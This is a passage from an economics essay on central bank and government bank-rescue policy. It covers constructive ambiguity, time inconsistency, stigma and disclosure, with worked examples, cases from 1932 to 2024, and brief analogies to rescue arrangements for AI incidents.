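This example uses invented numbers that follow his formulas. Depositors can keep 100 safely, with no return, or put it in a bank. The bank invests it in a project that returns 120 with a probability of 60 per cent and otherwise 80, which makes 104 on average. If the project goes badly and the authorities close the bank, depositors share the 80 and the bankers pay a penalty equal to a quarter of the shortfall. If the authorities rescue the bank, depositors get everything they were promised, but the bankers pay a penalty equal to the whole shortfall. Closure is therefore worse for depositors, and rescue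 is worse for bankers.

| What people expect | Highest interest bankers can offer | Lowest interest depositors will accept |
|---|---|---|
| Certain rescue | 4 per cent | 0 per cent |
| Rescue at known odds of one in two | 8.2 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Certain closure | 14.3 per cent | 13.3 per cent |
| No known odds, and each side fears the worst | 4 per cent | 13.3 per cent |

In the first three rows, the two sides can agree on a rate, and the money goes into the better investment. In the last row they can't, so depositors keep their money in the safe asset and the better investment gets nothing, even though everyone would gain from it on average. Any announced policy, including a promise to close every failed bank, would have been better here than announcing nothing.

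The harm from ambiguity depends on how risky the times are. If the project succeeds 80 per cent of the time, bankers who fear the worst can still offer 12 per cent, and depositors who fear the worst will accept 5 per cent, so ambiguity does no harm. Vinogradov thinks this may explain why nobody minded constructive ambiguity before 2007 and why banks were slow to lend afterwards, though he says many other things also held back lending. His model has no moral hazard, so it can measure the harm from ambiguity but not whether the extra caution is worth that harm.

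He proposes that the authorities tie rescue to a public economic indicator that fluctuates in a known pattern, such as national output. Bankers and depositors would then assign the same odds to a rescue, and the authorities could still avoid promising to save everyone. He also suggests lowering the penalties on bankers, which would let them offer depositors more.

A published indicator could weaken the deterrent, though. Suppose the authorities promise to rescue failed banks in any year when output shrinks, which happens one year in eight. Banks fail more often in bad years, so perhaps half of all failed gambles would qualify for rescue, rather than an eighth. At those odds, the owners in the first example would gamble unless the rescuer also charged them 2 of their 4.

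Silence also makes it easier for the rescuer to put off a decision. Enoch warns that ambiguity may lead to excessive forbearance, or letting a troubled bank carry on when the authorities should step in. Vinogradov cites a survey in which 10 of 28 deposit insurers did not deny letting insolvent banks operate for long periods. In the United States, First City Bancorporation, with 59 branches, operated this way from 1988 to 1992, when recurring losses forced its closure. Vinogradov sees some advantage in forbearance, because a bank that stays open has to make up its old losses, whereas closure lets its owners walk away. But he too wants the regulator to tell the public what the odds are.

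### Promising rescue from bad luck

The strongest reply in favour of rules is that a promise of rescue need not make banks careless. In *Bank bailouts*, Cordella and Levy Yeyati (2003) study a central bank that promises in advance to rescue banks that fail when the wider economy is in trouble. A bank that expects to survive the next slump has more future profits to lose, so it takes more care to avoid failing for other reasons. They call this the "value effect" and find that it more than outweighs the moral hazard that the promise creates.

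Suppose a careful bank earns 5 every year. A gambling bank has a 90 per cent chance each year of earning 7.5, and otherwise earns nothing and fails. One year in five ends in a slump that ruins every bank. Owners value money a year away at 90 per cent of its face value. The table shows each bank's total value to its owners under three policies.

| Policy | Careful every year | Gambling every year |
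|---|---|---|
| No rescue | 17.9 | 19.2 |
| Promised rescue in slumps only | 50 | 39.2 |
| Promised rescue after any failure | 50 | 67.5 |

Without rescue, a bank's owners profit more from gambling than from caution, because a slump will probably close the bank before long whatever they do. A promise of rescue in slumps makes the bank's future worth protecting, so caution becomes more profitable, even though the promise also saves gamblers who fail in a slump. Extending the promise to every failure makes gambling more profitable again. The promise therefore has to be limited to conditions that banks can't cause, and people have to believe it.

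*Government Guarantees, Transparency, and Bank Risk-taking* (Cordella, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2016) examines risks that banks control. If the state protects shareholders against these risks, banks always take more of them. If it protects only creditors, the result depends on how many of them can see what the bank is doing. Creditors who can see charge a reckless bank more, and a guarantee removes that restraint. Creditors who can't see charge the same either way, so a guarantee mainly makes borrowing cheaper, which gives the bank more profit to lose and more reason to check its loans. But when banks also choose how much of their funding comes from their owners, a guarantee leads them to borrow more and take more risk.

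An AI regime could distinguish risks that a party controls from risks it doesn't more easily than a central bank can. A hospital has little control over whether someone else's AI agent breaks into it, so a firm promise of help would probably not make it much more careless. A developer has a good deal of influence over whether it loses control of its own model. The hospital could still neglect its security, so even a promise to the hospital might need some conditions.

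Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski (2014), in *Bailouts and Systemic Insurance*, find a similar effect for contagion. A bank that may fail because its neighbours fail has less reason to be careful, and a promise to protect it from their failures restores some of that reason. The effect is strongest when contagion is likely and rescued banks keep little profit. They suggest making rescues less profitable instead of harder to get, which is close to charging the owners 3 of their 4.

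Evidence from real banks partly supports each side. *The ex ante versus ex post effect of public guarantees* uses changes in banks' credit ratings that were unrelated to the banks' own condition to compare how banks with higher and lower chances of a bailout then behaved. In calm times, banks with a better chance of rescue took more risk, as Corrigan would have expected. During the crisis, they increased their risk-taking less than banks that were unlikely to get help. This seems to be partly because supported banks could borrow more cheaply and so had more to protect, although the study could not rule out other causes.

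## Whether the rescuer can keep to either policy

Ambiguity deters risk-taking only if the rescuer lets some banks fail, and a rule like Bagehot's works only if the rescuer turns away those the rule excludes. Such refusals are easy to announce in a quiet year but very hard to carry out when a bank is about to close. Economists use the term "time inconsistency" for this gap between what a rescuer wants to announce beforehand and what it wants to do in a crisis.

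Suppose closing a failed bank costs the country 20, in lost savings, lost credit and trouble at other banks, and rescuing it costs 8. A careful bank fails about once in fifty years and a reckless one about once in five.

| What banks expect | How they lend | Failures | Cost of each failure | Average cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Carefully | One year in fifty | 20 | 0.4 |
| Rescue | Recklessly | One year in five | 8 | 1.6 |

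In a quiet year the rescuer does best if banks expect refusal, so it announces that it will rescue nobody. When a bank fails anyway, its bad loans are already on its books and a refusal can't undo them. Refusal would cost 20 and a rescue costs 8, so the rescuer pays for the rescue. Bankers can foresee this, so they disregard the announcement and lend recklessly, and the country pays 1.6 a year on average instead of 0.4.

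A refusal would also teach other banks to be careful, but that benefit comes slowly, while the officials who refuse have to answer for the extra 12 within days. Banks' creditors understand this too. *Regulatory Capital*, from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre in Virginia, points out that creditors who expect a rescue lend to the largest banks at lower interest rates, which in effect subsidises those banks.

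Vagueness does not remove the problem, because a rescuer that has only said "perhaps" still compares 20 with 8. To stay unpredictable, it would have to refuse some banks that it wanted to save. Goodfriend and Lacker (1999), in *Limited Commitment and Central Bank Lending*, compare this to spinning a roulette wheel before each loan and obeying the result, but they argue that in any particular case the central bank would want to ignore the wheel.

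Tax authorities manage to audit people at random, partly because they have learned that evasion rises when they stop. They also audit so many returns that no single audit changes anyone's view of the odds of being audited. Emergency loans are rare, so each new kind of rescue raises expectations of further rescues. Goodfriend and Lacker think ambiguity may therefore lead to more lending over time.

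A rescuer can credibly refuse to save a bank that is cheap to close. If closing a small bank with few ties to others costs 5, the rescuer saves money by refusing, and the bank's owners know it. A vague policy therefore becomes two fairly definite ones, rescue for large, connected banks and refusal for small ones. Only banks near the dividing line are uncertain whether they would be rescued, and they have a reason to grow.

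### Too many to fail

A regulator may also rescue a small bank it would otherwise refuse if many others fail at the same time. Acharya and Yorulmazer argue in *Too many to fail* that a regulator need not rescue a single failed bank, because healthy banks can buy it. When many banks fail together, there are too few buyers, and the regulator does better to rescue some or all of them. Banks that foresee this have a reason to take the same risks as each other.

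Suppose two banks each have a 10 per cent chance of failing. If both fail, a rescue leaves each bank's owners with 4. If only one fails, the survivor buys it cheaply and gains 2. If the banks make different loans, both fail only 1 per cent of the time and each is the lone survivor 9 per cent of the time, so each bank's owners gain 0.22 on average. If they make the same loans, they always fail together, and the average gain is 0.4. The banks will therefore copy each other unless buying a failed rival is worth more than being rescued. Acharya and Yorulmazer find that small banks have the stronger incentive to herd, probably because a small bank is in a poor position to buy a big one.

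Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, reach a similar result by looking at the tools governments use for rescues. The main ones, such as interest rate cuts, affect the whole economy. They waste money on bad projects and encourage the next round of risky borrowing, and these costs are about the same however many banks need saving. If a cut wastes 30 and saving each bank gains 12 (the gap between 20 and 8), the government will act for three banks but not for two.

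A bank that relies on short-term borrowing is in danger if few other banks do, but fairly safe if most do. A cautious bank in a reckless market gives up profit every year to protect itself from a crisis in which the government would have helped it anyway. "It is unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles," Farhi and Tirole write. They connect this to the years before 2008, when vehicles that ABN Amro ran off its balance sheet owed short-term lenders about twice the bank's equity. In their model, breaking up large banks would achieve nothing, because the problem is many banks taking the same risk at once. They recommend limits on short-term debt, applied first to the institutions that governments would be most tempted to rescue.

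Users of AI could fall into this position without planning to. If most hospitals in several countries chose one developer's popular model, each for good reasons of its own, a fault in it would hit them all at once. Their governments would then probably find it impossible to refuse help, whatever they had said beforehand.

### Why limits on lending give way

A published rule has the same trouble when it requires the central bank to refuse a loan. Goodfriend and Lacker compare central banks with commercial banks, which refuse credit fairly often. A firm that arranges a credit line agrees to conditions, such as keeping a minimum net worth. If the firm breaks one, the bank can withdraw the credit or demand stricter terms, and it wants to because its own money is at risk. The contract also commits the bank to lend when it would rather not. A central bank has the opposite problem of wanting to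 lend when it should refuse.

Officials would take the blame for any crisis that followed a refusal, and nobody can prove, before or after a rescue, that the markets would have coped without it. Good collateral, which Bagehot relied on, weakens the motive to refuse because it shifts any loss to other creditors or the deposit insurance fund.

Goodfriend and Lacker conclude that only a reputation for refusing to lend can bind a central bank, and they take the Federal Reserve's fight against inflation as a guide. People did not believe the Fed would tolerate unemployment to control prices until it had gone through with a serious recession in the early 1980s. Goodfriend and Lacker expected that it might likewise take crises of increasing severity to make lending restraint credible. In 1999 they knew of no case in which a financial crisis had followed a Fed refusal to lend.

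A rescuer in an AI incident might face the commercial bank's problem too. A government with forty good engineers may want to keep them all at home if the same fault threatens its own systems. A promise to help other states would then need binding terms to make an unwilling rescuer act.

### The American rescues of 2008 and 2023

| Case | What officials had said | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Bear Stearns, an investment bank, March 2008 | Nothing definite. The law let the Fed lend to such firms in "unusual and exigent circumstances" | Lent about $29 billion to help JPMorgan Chase buy it |
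| Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, September 2008 | The Treasury secretary told bankers that there would be no public money | Refused a rescue, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September |
| AIG, an insurer, September 2008 | Nothing definite | Offered up to $85 billion on 16 September, in return for nearly 80 per cent of the company |
| Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023 | Deposit insurance covers $250,000 per customer | Promised every depositor full repayment two days after the bank closed |

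Policy towards the investment banks in 2008 was ambiguous, and creditors interpreted it in light of the Bear Stearns rescue. Reserve Primary, a large money market fund, bought a lot of Lehman's debt in the months before the bankruptcy, and the Mercatus Center infers that it was counting on the authorities to step in. When Lehman failed, the fund could no longer repay its investors in full. Withdrawals spread to other funds, and on 19 September the Treasury announced a guarantee for money market funds. In early October, Congress approved $700 billion to support the financial system.

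Ambiguity worked badly in this case because it had not made Lehman's creditors careful and it left them unprepared for a refusal. The Fed's refusal to rescue lasted about a day before it lent to AIG. Officials later said Lehman had lacked the security for a legal loan, which some economists dispute. Either way, the week's events did more to convince markets that refusals are dangerous than to give the Fed the reputation Goodfriend and Lacker had in mind.

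The 2023 case involved a clear rule. Silicon Valley Bank lent to technology start-ups, and about 94 per cent of its deposits were above the insurance limit. On Thursday 9 March customers tried to withdraw $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) said that customers above the limit would get part of their money within a week and a certificate for the rest, to be paid as the FDIC sold the bank's assets. On Sunday the Treasury, the Fed and the FDIC announced that all depositors would have all their money on Monday, and did the same for Signature Bank. Shareholders got no protection, and the senior managers lost their jobs.

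Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen told senators that week that other uninsured depositors would get this treatment only if their losses would endanger the whole system. A few days later she told bankers that similar action could be warranted for smaller banks. These statements made the policy ambiguous again, but depositors had already seen what officials did under pressure. The published limit still held where a failure threatened nobody else. When a tiny bank in Lindsay, Oklahoma, failed in October 2024, uninsured depositors at first got half of their money above the limit.

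Britain had also found its deposit insurance limit unworkable during the run on Northern Rock in 2007.

### When the rescuer doesn't know how bad it is

So far the rescuer has known how much damage a failure would do. *Uncertainty as Commitment* (Nosal and Ordoñez, 2013) models a rescuer that doesn't know this, because the first bank in trouble may be an isolated case or the start of a general crisis. When the authorities rescued Continental Illinois in 1984, the FDIC's staff had little data and thought that more than 2,000 banks might be at risk. The authorities let Lehman fail partly because they hoped another company would take it over.

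Their simplest example has two banks, each with a project that may suddenly need 1 more in cash. The numbers below are invented to fit their conditions. A finished project pays 4. There is a 30 per cent chance that both projects need cash, a 40 per cent chance that only one does, and a 30 per cent chance that neither does. A healthy bank can buy the other's project and finish it for 1. Public money can also finish a project, but every 1 that the government provides costs society 3. The government also can't target the help, so a healthy bank would collect it too.

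If the government can see everything, it steps in only when both banks are in trouble. Setting aside 1 in cash then benefits a bank only when it alone is in trouble. That benefit is worth 0.8 on average, so the bank sets nothing aside. If the government made a binding promise never to help, the cash would be worth 2, and both banks would hold it.

Suppose the government sees one bank in trouble and doesn't know about the other. The chance that both are in trouble is 60 per cent. Helping at once is worth 0.8 on average, because it may save two projects but may also waste money on a healthy bank. Waiting is worth 1.8. It loses the first project if both banks are in trouble, but otherwise the healthy bank takes over and finishes the project cheaply. The government therefore waits, and if the second bank also turns out to be in trouble, it gets help that the first did not.

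The bank with less cash runs out first, so each bank wants to hold slightly more than its rival. If neither holds any, a bank that adds a tiny amount goes from an even chance of being first to being certain of being second, which is worth about 0.6. The rival responds by holding a little more, and this continues until both can cover their own needs. Without any promise from anyone, both banks end up as careful as they would have been under a binding refusal.

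This works only if the government thinks an isolated failure is reasonably likely. With these numbers, it would help at once if the chance of a general crisis were above 80 per cent. The government must also be unable to keep the first bank alive while it investigates, which is realistic for a bank that borrows overnight. In a fuller version, where luck also affects a bank's cash, banks settle somewhere between recklessness and full caution. More banks strengthen the effect, because a healthy buyer is more likely to exist. One very large bank weakens it. The government would have to rescue that bank even if it failed first, so smaller banks can take nearly as much risk as the large one without being the first to fail.

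Corrigan wanted the authorities to hide their intentions, whereas in this model the banks understand the government's intentions perfectly and are disciplined by its lack of information. That makes the policy easier to keep, since the government wants to wait anyway. But if the first to be seen in trouble gets the worst treatment, an AI operator that can hide an incident has a strong reason to let someone else report first, which works against early warning.

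### What German banks did

German savings banks are small local lenders that the state used to guarantee. After a lawsuit, the European Union ordered Germany in July 2001 to end the guarantees in stages by July 2005. Because the order came from a competition dispute and the banks were not in crisis, *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2010) could study the change without having to separate it from the effects of a panic. The study matched banks to their business borrowers from 1996 to 2006.

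The savings banks dropped their riskiest borrowers. The average borrower's Z-score, a measure of financial health, rose by 7.5 per cent, and the average loan shrank by 17.2 per cent. Borrowers who stayed paid interest rates 0.46 percentage points higher, despite being safer. Banks that had taken more risk before 2001, and so had gained more from the guarantee, changed the most. German banks that had never had the guarantee showed none of these changes. If anything, their borrowers got riskier in the 2002–2003 recession. The journal version by Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2014) keeps the findings on riskier borrowers and the comparison group.

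*Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline* studies the same event and reaches the opposite conclusion, that the savings banks took more risk afterwards. Their borrowing costs rose because the larger regional banks in the same public network had also lost their guarantees and passed on their higher costs. The savings banks then had less future profit to protect, which is Cordella and Levy Yeyati's value effect in reverse. The first study has the advantage of detailed data on borrowers and an unaffected comparison group, but the disagreement leaves the total effect uncertain.

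Dam and Koetter (2011), in *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard*, study all 3,517 German banks from 1995 to 2006. In an average year about 8 per cent of them were in distress. Most of these got new capital from their industry's insurance funds, and the rest had to merge with healthier banks. Every rescued bank was already in trouble, so comparing rescued banks with others would prove little. Dam and Koetter instead estimate each bank's chance of rescue if it got into trouble, partly from regional politics, which they assume affects rescues but not the riskiness of loans. They then test whether banks with a higher chance of rescue, including healthy ones, got into trouble more often.

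In the earlier version of the paper, raising a bank's expected chance of rescue from one standard deviation below the average to one above (from fairly low to fairly high) raised its yearly chance of distress from about 6.2 to 9.9 per cent. The published version, *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard* (Dam and Koetter, 2012), reports a rise from 6.6 to 9.4 per cent. The earlier version also found that supervisors' measures against managers, such as dismissal, reduced the effect. Fines reduced it less, and warnings and limits on a bank's business did not reduce it. This fits Goodhart's story about Volcker, in which the banker loses his job.

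The two studies concern different policies. The savings banks had an open-ended promise with no penalty rate or conditions, so the 2001 change is evidence against promising to cover everything, but weaker evidence about a strict rule like Bagehot's. The banks in Dam and Koetter mostly faced ambiguity, since the rescuers tried to be unpredictable. But the banks still behaved as if they could estimate the odds of rescue, and they took more risk where the odds were better. This supports the doubt that a vague policy hides much from experienced bankers. Neither study compares a vague policy with a conditional promise, so the choice between the two still depends largely on theory and on cases like those of 2008 and 2023.

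### Devices that make a promise hold

A statute can make a refusal to rescue believable by taking the choice away from the rescuer. *Rules vs. discretion in times of financial innovation* (Freixas and Parigi, 2009) models a regulator who may prefer to add capital to a bank that is short of it. Bank managers who foresee this make less effort to avoid the shortfall. A law that forces the regulator to restrict the bank instead increases their effort but gives up flexibility in the crisis. In the model, the law is the better choice when public money is costly to raise and managers respond strongly to incentives.

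The United States passed such a law in 1991. Banks with capital above 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets face no restrictions. Below that, regulators must limit activities such as dividends, executive pay and growth, with closure as the last step. But the trigger depends on the bank's accounts, which often lag behind its real losses. The Bank of New England's property loans went bad after the mid-1980s, but regulators did not declare it insolvent until January 1991, when the FDIC estimated the cost at around $2 billion.

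The 1991 law also has an exception for threats to the whole financial system, which officials used in 2023. Its limits on Fed lending to weak banks have a similar exception, and Goodfriend and Lacker calculate that the Fed's loans to Continental Illinois would have satisfied those limits. A legislature could leave out such exceptions, but then a disaster could occur that no one was legally allowed to stop.

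Published criteria are a weaker device because the rescuer can change them, but they let outsiders check whether it kept its word. Tucker (2016), in *How Can Central Banks Deliver Credible Commitment and Be “Emergency Institutions”?*, wants central banks to explain beforehand how they judge a borrower's solvency and value its collateral, and to let others assess their decisions after a delay. He grants that these decisions are harder to assess than interest-rate policy because emergencies are rare.

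Prior funding instead lowers the cost of refusing. In the first example, refusing a rescue cost 20 and rescuing cost 8. If shareholders and bondholders have agreed in advance to absorb losses, and the authorities can keep payments running while they wind the bank up, closing it might cost only 6. The rescuer would then prefer to refuse. Tucker asks legislators to provide such a regime for bankrupt banks so that the lender of last resort can credibly refuse. *Ending too big to fail* (2016) describes the British version, which bases the amount of loss-absorbing debt and capital each bank must hold on how the authorities plan to deal with its failure.

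Making a bank's creditors take losses in this way, usually by turning their debt into shares, is called a bail-in. Denmark imposed losses of 41 per cent on some creditors and depositors of Amagerbanken in 2011. In 2013 the Bank of Cyprus turned 47.5 per cent of its deposits above €100,000 into shares.

Pandolfi (2018), in *Bail-in vs. Bailout*, shows that bail-ins also have a time-inconsistency problem. Once a bank has failed, a bail-in is the cheapest way to rebuild it. Creditors expect this and charge the bank more to borrow, which may lead it to monitor its loans less. In bad cases nobody will lend to it at any interest rate. He recommends that the government commit in advance to making creditors take most of the loss and covering a small part with public money. Where moral hazard is too severe or public money too costly, he thinks the government should commit to closing failed banks.

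In an AI emergency, the nearest equivalent would be a tested backup for a hospital or payments system, so that a rescuer could insist on switching off a faulty model without shutting down the service. Engineers already under contract would help with the other problem, a rescuer's reluctance to send its staff.

The last device is to give the decision to someone else. In the United States the Fed needs the Treasury secretary's approval for some emergency lending, and the Bank of England needs the chancellor's permission to go beyond its published terms. Tucker supports this mainly because he thinks elected politicians should answer for such choices. Needing permission also encourages the central bank to make its published terms as complete as possible, so that it rarely has to ask. But an outside decision-maker will only hold a rescuer to its refusals if it has less to lose from a collapse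 than the rescuer does. In March 2023 the Treasury secretary, the Fed's board and the FDIC's board all had to agree to protect Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, and they did so in a weekend.

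## How rescue terms affect when banks ask for help

A bank that asks for an emergency loan reveals that it needs one. The stigma can hurt the bank more than the loan helps, so the bank has a reason to delay asking and hope the trouble passes.

Suppose a bank is short of cash and can ask for a loan today or wait a month. If it asks today and gets the loan, its owners lose 4: a charge of 1, and 3 in lost business when others learn of the loan. If it waits, the trouble has a three-in-four chance of passing at no cost. Otherwise the bank has to ask later, in worse shape, and the owners lose 20 if it gets the loan. If the rescuer refuses at either point, the owners lose 30, because others then know that the bank needed help and didn't get it.

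| Owners' average loss | Asks today | Waits a month |
|---|---|---|
| The loan is certain | 4 | 5 |
| One-in-ten chance of refusal | 6.6 | 5.25 |

The bank asks today if it is sure of getting the loan and waits if it isn't. About a one-in-23 chance of refusal is enough to make it wait. Doubt about the terms discourages asking early more than it discourages waiting, because a bank that waits will probably never have to ask. Doubt about the price of the loan, or about whether the managers will keep their jobs, should have a similar effect.

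Clear terms remove only some of the reasons to wait. If the lost business cost 5 instead of 3, the bank would wait even if it were sure to get the loan. The case for publishing terms therefore depends partly on the size of the stigma, which economists have measured in two American crises.

### What banks paid to avoid the Federal Reserve

The discount window is the Federal Reserve's standing facility for emergency loans. Until 2003 the Fed lent there below the market rate and made banks show that they had tried other lenders first, so borrowing marked a bank as unable to borrow elsewhere. It then began charging more than the market rate and stopped asking sound banks why they needed the money. In August 2007 it halved that premium to half a percentage point, offered loans for up to 30 days and described borrowing as a sign of strength, but banks still avoided the window.

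That December the Fed began auctioning loans every two weeks, mostly for 28 days. The same banks could borrow at the auctions and at the window, against the same collateral. Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues (2011), in *Discount Window Stigma during the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis*, saw that this overlap could reveal stigma. Every winner paid the lowest winning bid, and a losing bank could still borrow from the window and get the money on the same day as the winners. So a bank that didn't mind being seen at the window had no reason to bid above the window's rate. If the window charged 3 per cent, a bank that bid 3.5 risked paying up to half a percentage point more for the same money.

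Between December 2007 and September 2008, 185 banks took part in the 21 auctions, and 56 per cent of their bids were above the window's rate. Half of the banks that ever bid above that rate did so in at least two-thirds of the auctions they entered, so occasional mistakes can't explain the pattern. Their bids averaged 0.44 percentage points above the window's rate, and 1.43 points just after Lehman failed. Rates in two private markets with broadly similar lending terms gave premiums of 0.42 and 0.46 points. These figures are minimums, since a bank may have been willing to pay more than it bid.

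Despite the premium, 118 of the 185 banks also borrowed from the window at least once, typically overnight, when a 28-day auction loan would have cost them more than twice as much in interest. So banks accepted the stigma when the saving was large enough.

Banks that bid at the auctions had about $730 million outstanding there on average, against about $120 million at the discount window, although the lender and the collateral were the same. The Fed designed the auctions so that banks came forward as a group, with at least ten winners whenever an auction sold out. The money arrived three days later, which also made it harder to infer that a winner was desperate. An AI body could copy some of this by collecting reports from all operators on fixed dates, but if those dates were two weeks apart, news of a spreading attack could be delayed by up to two weeks.

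### When the borrowers' names came out

In February 1932 the US government opened the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), which lent discreetly to struggling banks and used secret codes in its messages. That July Congress required the RFC to report who was borrowing. On 22 August the *New York Times* printed the first list of borrowers, which the Clerk of the House of Representatives had released on his own initiative.

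Because the lists were partial, Anbil (2018), in *Managing stigma during a financial crisis*, could compare the named banks with those left off. Depositors withdrew more from the named banks. Vossmeyer (2016), in *Analysis of Stigma and Bank Behavior*, reports that a 2015 draft put the effect at a 5 to 7 per cent loss in the ratio of deposits to assets. The 2017 draft, *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis*, found that the stigma on banks named early faded once later lists had named others, which fits the success of the Fed's auctions.

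Vossmeyer asked whether publication also discouraged other banks from applying. She counted requests by day, using the RFC's index cards for Alabama, Arkansas, Michigan, Mississippi and Tennessee.

| Requests per day | Before names came out | After, until federal deposit insurance | With deposit insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 4.71 | 4.03 | 4.65 |
| From banks applying for the first time | 3.45 | 0.60 | 1.23 |

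Total borrowing from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC) barely fell, because existing borrowers kept coming back. Anbil and Vossmeyer (2017), in *Liquidity from Two Lending Facilities*, found that banks named on the lists were 52 per cent more likely to borrow from the RFC afterwards, because they had less to hide and were also losing deposits. Publicity therefore mainly deterred new borrowers, whose requests are the most useful for early warning. The named banks also cut their lending more than banks that had borrowed confidentially from the Fed.

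The raw fall in new applications probably overstates the effect of publicity, since many of the neediest banks had already applied by August 1932. But Vossmeyer found no rise in rejections that would explain the fall, and after allowing for the day-to-day trend, she still found a sharp drop dating from the first newspaper list. Joseph Mason, however, studying Federal Reserve member banks, found that publication had positive effects. The evidence that naming borrowers made other banks reluctant to apply is fairly strong, but the effect on the borrowers' own health is more disputed.

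### Northern Rock

Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, financed itself largely by selling packages of its loans and borrowing from other institutions. When those markets froze on 9 August 2007, it could borrow only for shorter and shorter periods. Banks pressed the Bank of England to lend against assets they could no longer sell. The Bank was reluctant, and on 12 September its governor, Mervyn King, warned Parliament that moral hazard "is no abstract concept" (quoted in Buiter 2007, *(Northern) Rock*).

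By then, senior people at the Bank and Northern Rock were already arranging a rescue loan, which they had begun discussing on 10 September. On 11 September the authorities decided that they couldn't keep it secret. Lawyers advised that European rules on market abuse prevented this, partly because Northern Rock had told investors where its money came from and not disclosing the loan might now mislead them. A loan of that size would probably have leaked anyway. Northern Rock asked to delay the announcement until Monday 17 September, and the authorities agreed.

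The BBC broke the story at 8.30 pm on Thursday 13 September, as the Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* recounts. Officials finished the terms overnight and announced them at 7 am on Friday. Long queues formed outside branches that day, and the bank's website crashed. It was the first run on a British bank's ordinary depositors since Victorian times.

The depositors had good reason to queue, because British deposit insurance then left them to bear part of the loss if a bank closed. The run stopped only after the chancellor of the exchequer, Alistair Darling, guaranteed Northern Rock's deposits on the Monday evening. Two days later the Bank said it would inject £10 billion into the money markets, which The Independent's *Credit crisis* called a U-turn, since King had argued against this a week earlier. The Bank replied that the situation had changed. It offered the money at a penalty rate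 in four auctions, and no bank bid in any of them. Some banks may have found the rate too high and others may have feared being noticed, but we can't tell from the auctions which mattered more.

King (2007) defended the Bank's caution in a speech in Belfast that October. He said the Bank could have hidden a loan to Northern Rock only by lending enormous sums to many banks at a rate they all found attractive. That would have meant giving up the penalty he relied on to discourage risk-taking.

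He contrasted Northern Rock with Countrywide, an American mortgage bank that depended on similar short-term funding. Countrywide had paid other banks for the right to borrow in an emergency, and on 17 August it drew $11.5 billion. Its depositors also queued, but only briefly, because American insurance covered them up to $100,000 and paid within days. Deposit insurance had also brought some new applicants to the RFC in 1934. In both cases, insured depositors had less reason to run when they learned that their bank had borrowed, so the bank had less to fear from asking for help.

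It is less clear how much Northern Rock itself delayed asking for help. The Treasury Committee was surprised that high-level talks about a loan had not begun before 10 September, a month after the markets froze. When Barclays borrowed from the Bank of England in late August, newspapers reported it almost immediately, and the market reaction gave any other bank a reason to hold off. No direct evidence links Northern Rock's timing to that episode.

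The delay after the request is better documented. The authorities had no terms ready for such a loan, no agreed wording for an announcement and no guarantee prepared in case depositors panicked. The Committee thought they should have finished and announced the loan within hours of deciding on it, and that a prompt announcement, before the leak, might have reassured depositors. Terms published in advance would have shortened this delay, even if they had not persuaded the bank to ask sooner.

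### The secret loans of 2008

A year later the Bank lent even more and kept the loans secret. HBOS, another large mortgage lender, began borrowing on 1 October 2008, about two weeks after Lehman failed. The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) followed on 7 October. Their combined debt to the Bank peaked at £61.5 billion on 17 October, and they had repaid it all by mid-January 2009. The Bank disclosed the loans to the public on 24 November 2009, nearly fourteen months after the first one.

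Plenderleith (2012), in *Review of the Bank of England's Provision of Emergency Liquidity Assistance*, explains how the Bank kept its emergency lending to HBOS and RBS secret. Since April 2008 it had been swapping Treasury bills for mortgage assets with banks generally. It gave HBOS and RBS the same kind of bills, so nobody in the market could tell the emergency bills from the others. The swaps did not appear in the Bank's weekly accounts. The chancellor did not tell even the chairs of the two parliamentary committees that would normally have heard about the government's guarantee of part of the lending.

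Plenderleith, a former Bank official who carried out the review at the request of the Bank's governing body, concluded that secrecy was right, and none of his interviewees disagreed. He thought HBOS would very probably have had to stop trading within days without the loan. Secrecy mattered most for HBOS between 1 and 8 October, when the government announced that it would put capital into the banks. RBS had first borrowed only the day before. After the announcement, both banks had public support, and it is harder to say what continued secrecy achieved.

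When the Bank finally disclosed the loans, markets hardly reacted. Plenderleith took this as support for the decision to wait, but it might equally mean the Bank could have disclosed them some months earlier without much harm. The secrecy also put others at a disadvantage. Lloyds TSB's shareholders voted in November 2008 to take over HBOS without knowing about the loans, and some members of the committee that sets interest rates did not know either.

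There is little sign that secrecy led either bank to ask for help early. The Bank of England had been watching HBOS's funding problems for most of 2008, yet HBOS borrowed only when it was days from closing. Deciding on secrecy case by case protects a bank once it has asked for help but does less to persuade it to ask, especially when the previous borrower's name reached the BBC within days.

Plenderleith suggested that the Bank of England could consider offering a loan to a bank under growing strain before the need became urgent. The bank would then not have to decide whether to ask, but this works only if the rescuer can see the strain, and in an AI incident it often can't.

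### Waiting to look sound

A struggling bank can sometimes avoid needing public money if its shareholders persuade creditors to accept less, for instance by swapping their debt for shares. Colliard and Gromb, in *Financial Restructuring and Resolution of Banks*, model these talks when the shareholders know how good the bank's loans are and the creditors don't. In their model, sound banks delay the talks to prove they are sound.

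Suppose the creditors will swap their debt for shares they believe are worth 48. A good bank would be worth 100 after a deal, so 48 per cent of its shares would be enough. A bad bank would be worth 60, so it would have to hand over 80 per cent. Creditors can't tell the two apart, and the bad bank would like to pass for the good one. But waiting is more dangerous for the bad bank, which has a 20 per cent chance of failing each week, against 2 per cent for the good one.

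| What shareholders keep on average | Settles at once and creditors assume it is bad | Waits five weeks and creditors assume it is good |
|---|---|---|
| Good bank | 20 | 47 |
| Bad bank | 12 | 10 |

The bad bank would still gain by waiting four weeks, but it would rather settle than wait five, so creditors can safely treat any bank that has waited five weeks as good. The wait has no other benefit, and about one good bank in ten fails during it.

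Rescue rules affect how long banks wait. Under strict bail-in rules, the value of creditors' debt depends more on the kind of bank they lent to. Good banks then have more reason to prove their quality, and delays grow. Colliard and Gromb (2018), in an earlier version of the paper, describe a different problem with very generous rescues. If the state is likely to pay, shareholders and creditors have little reason to settle among themselves at all.

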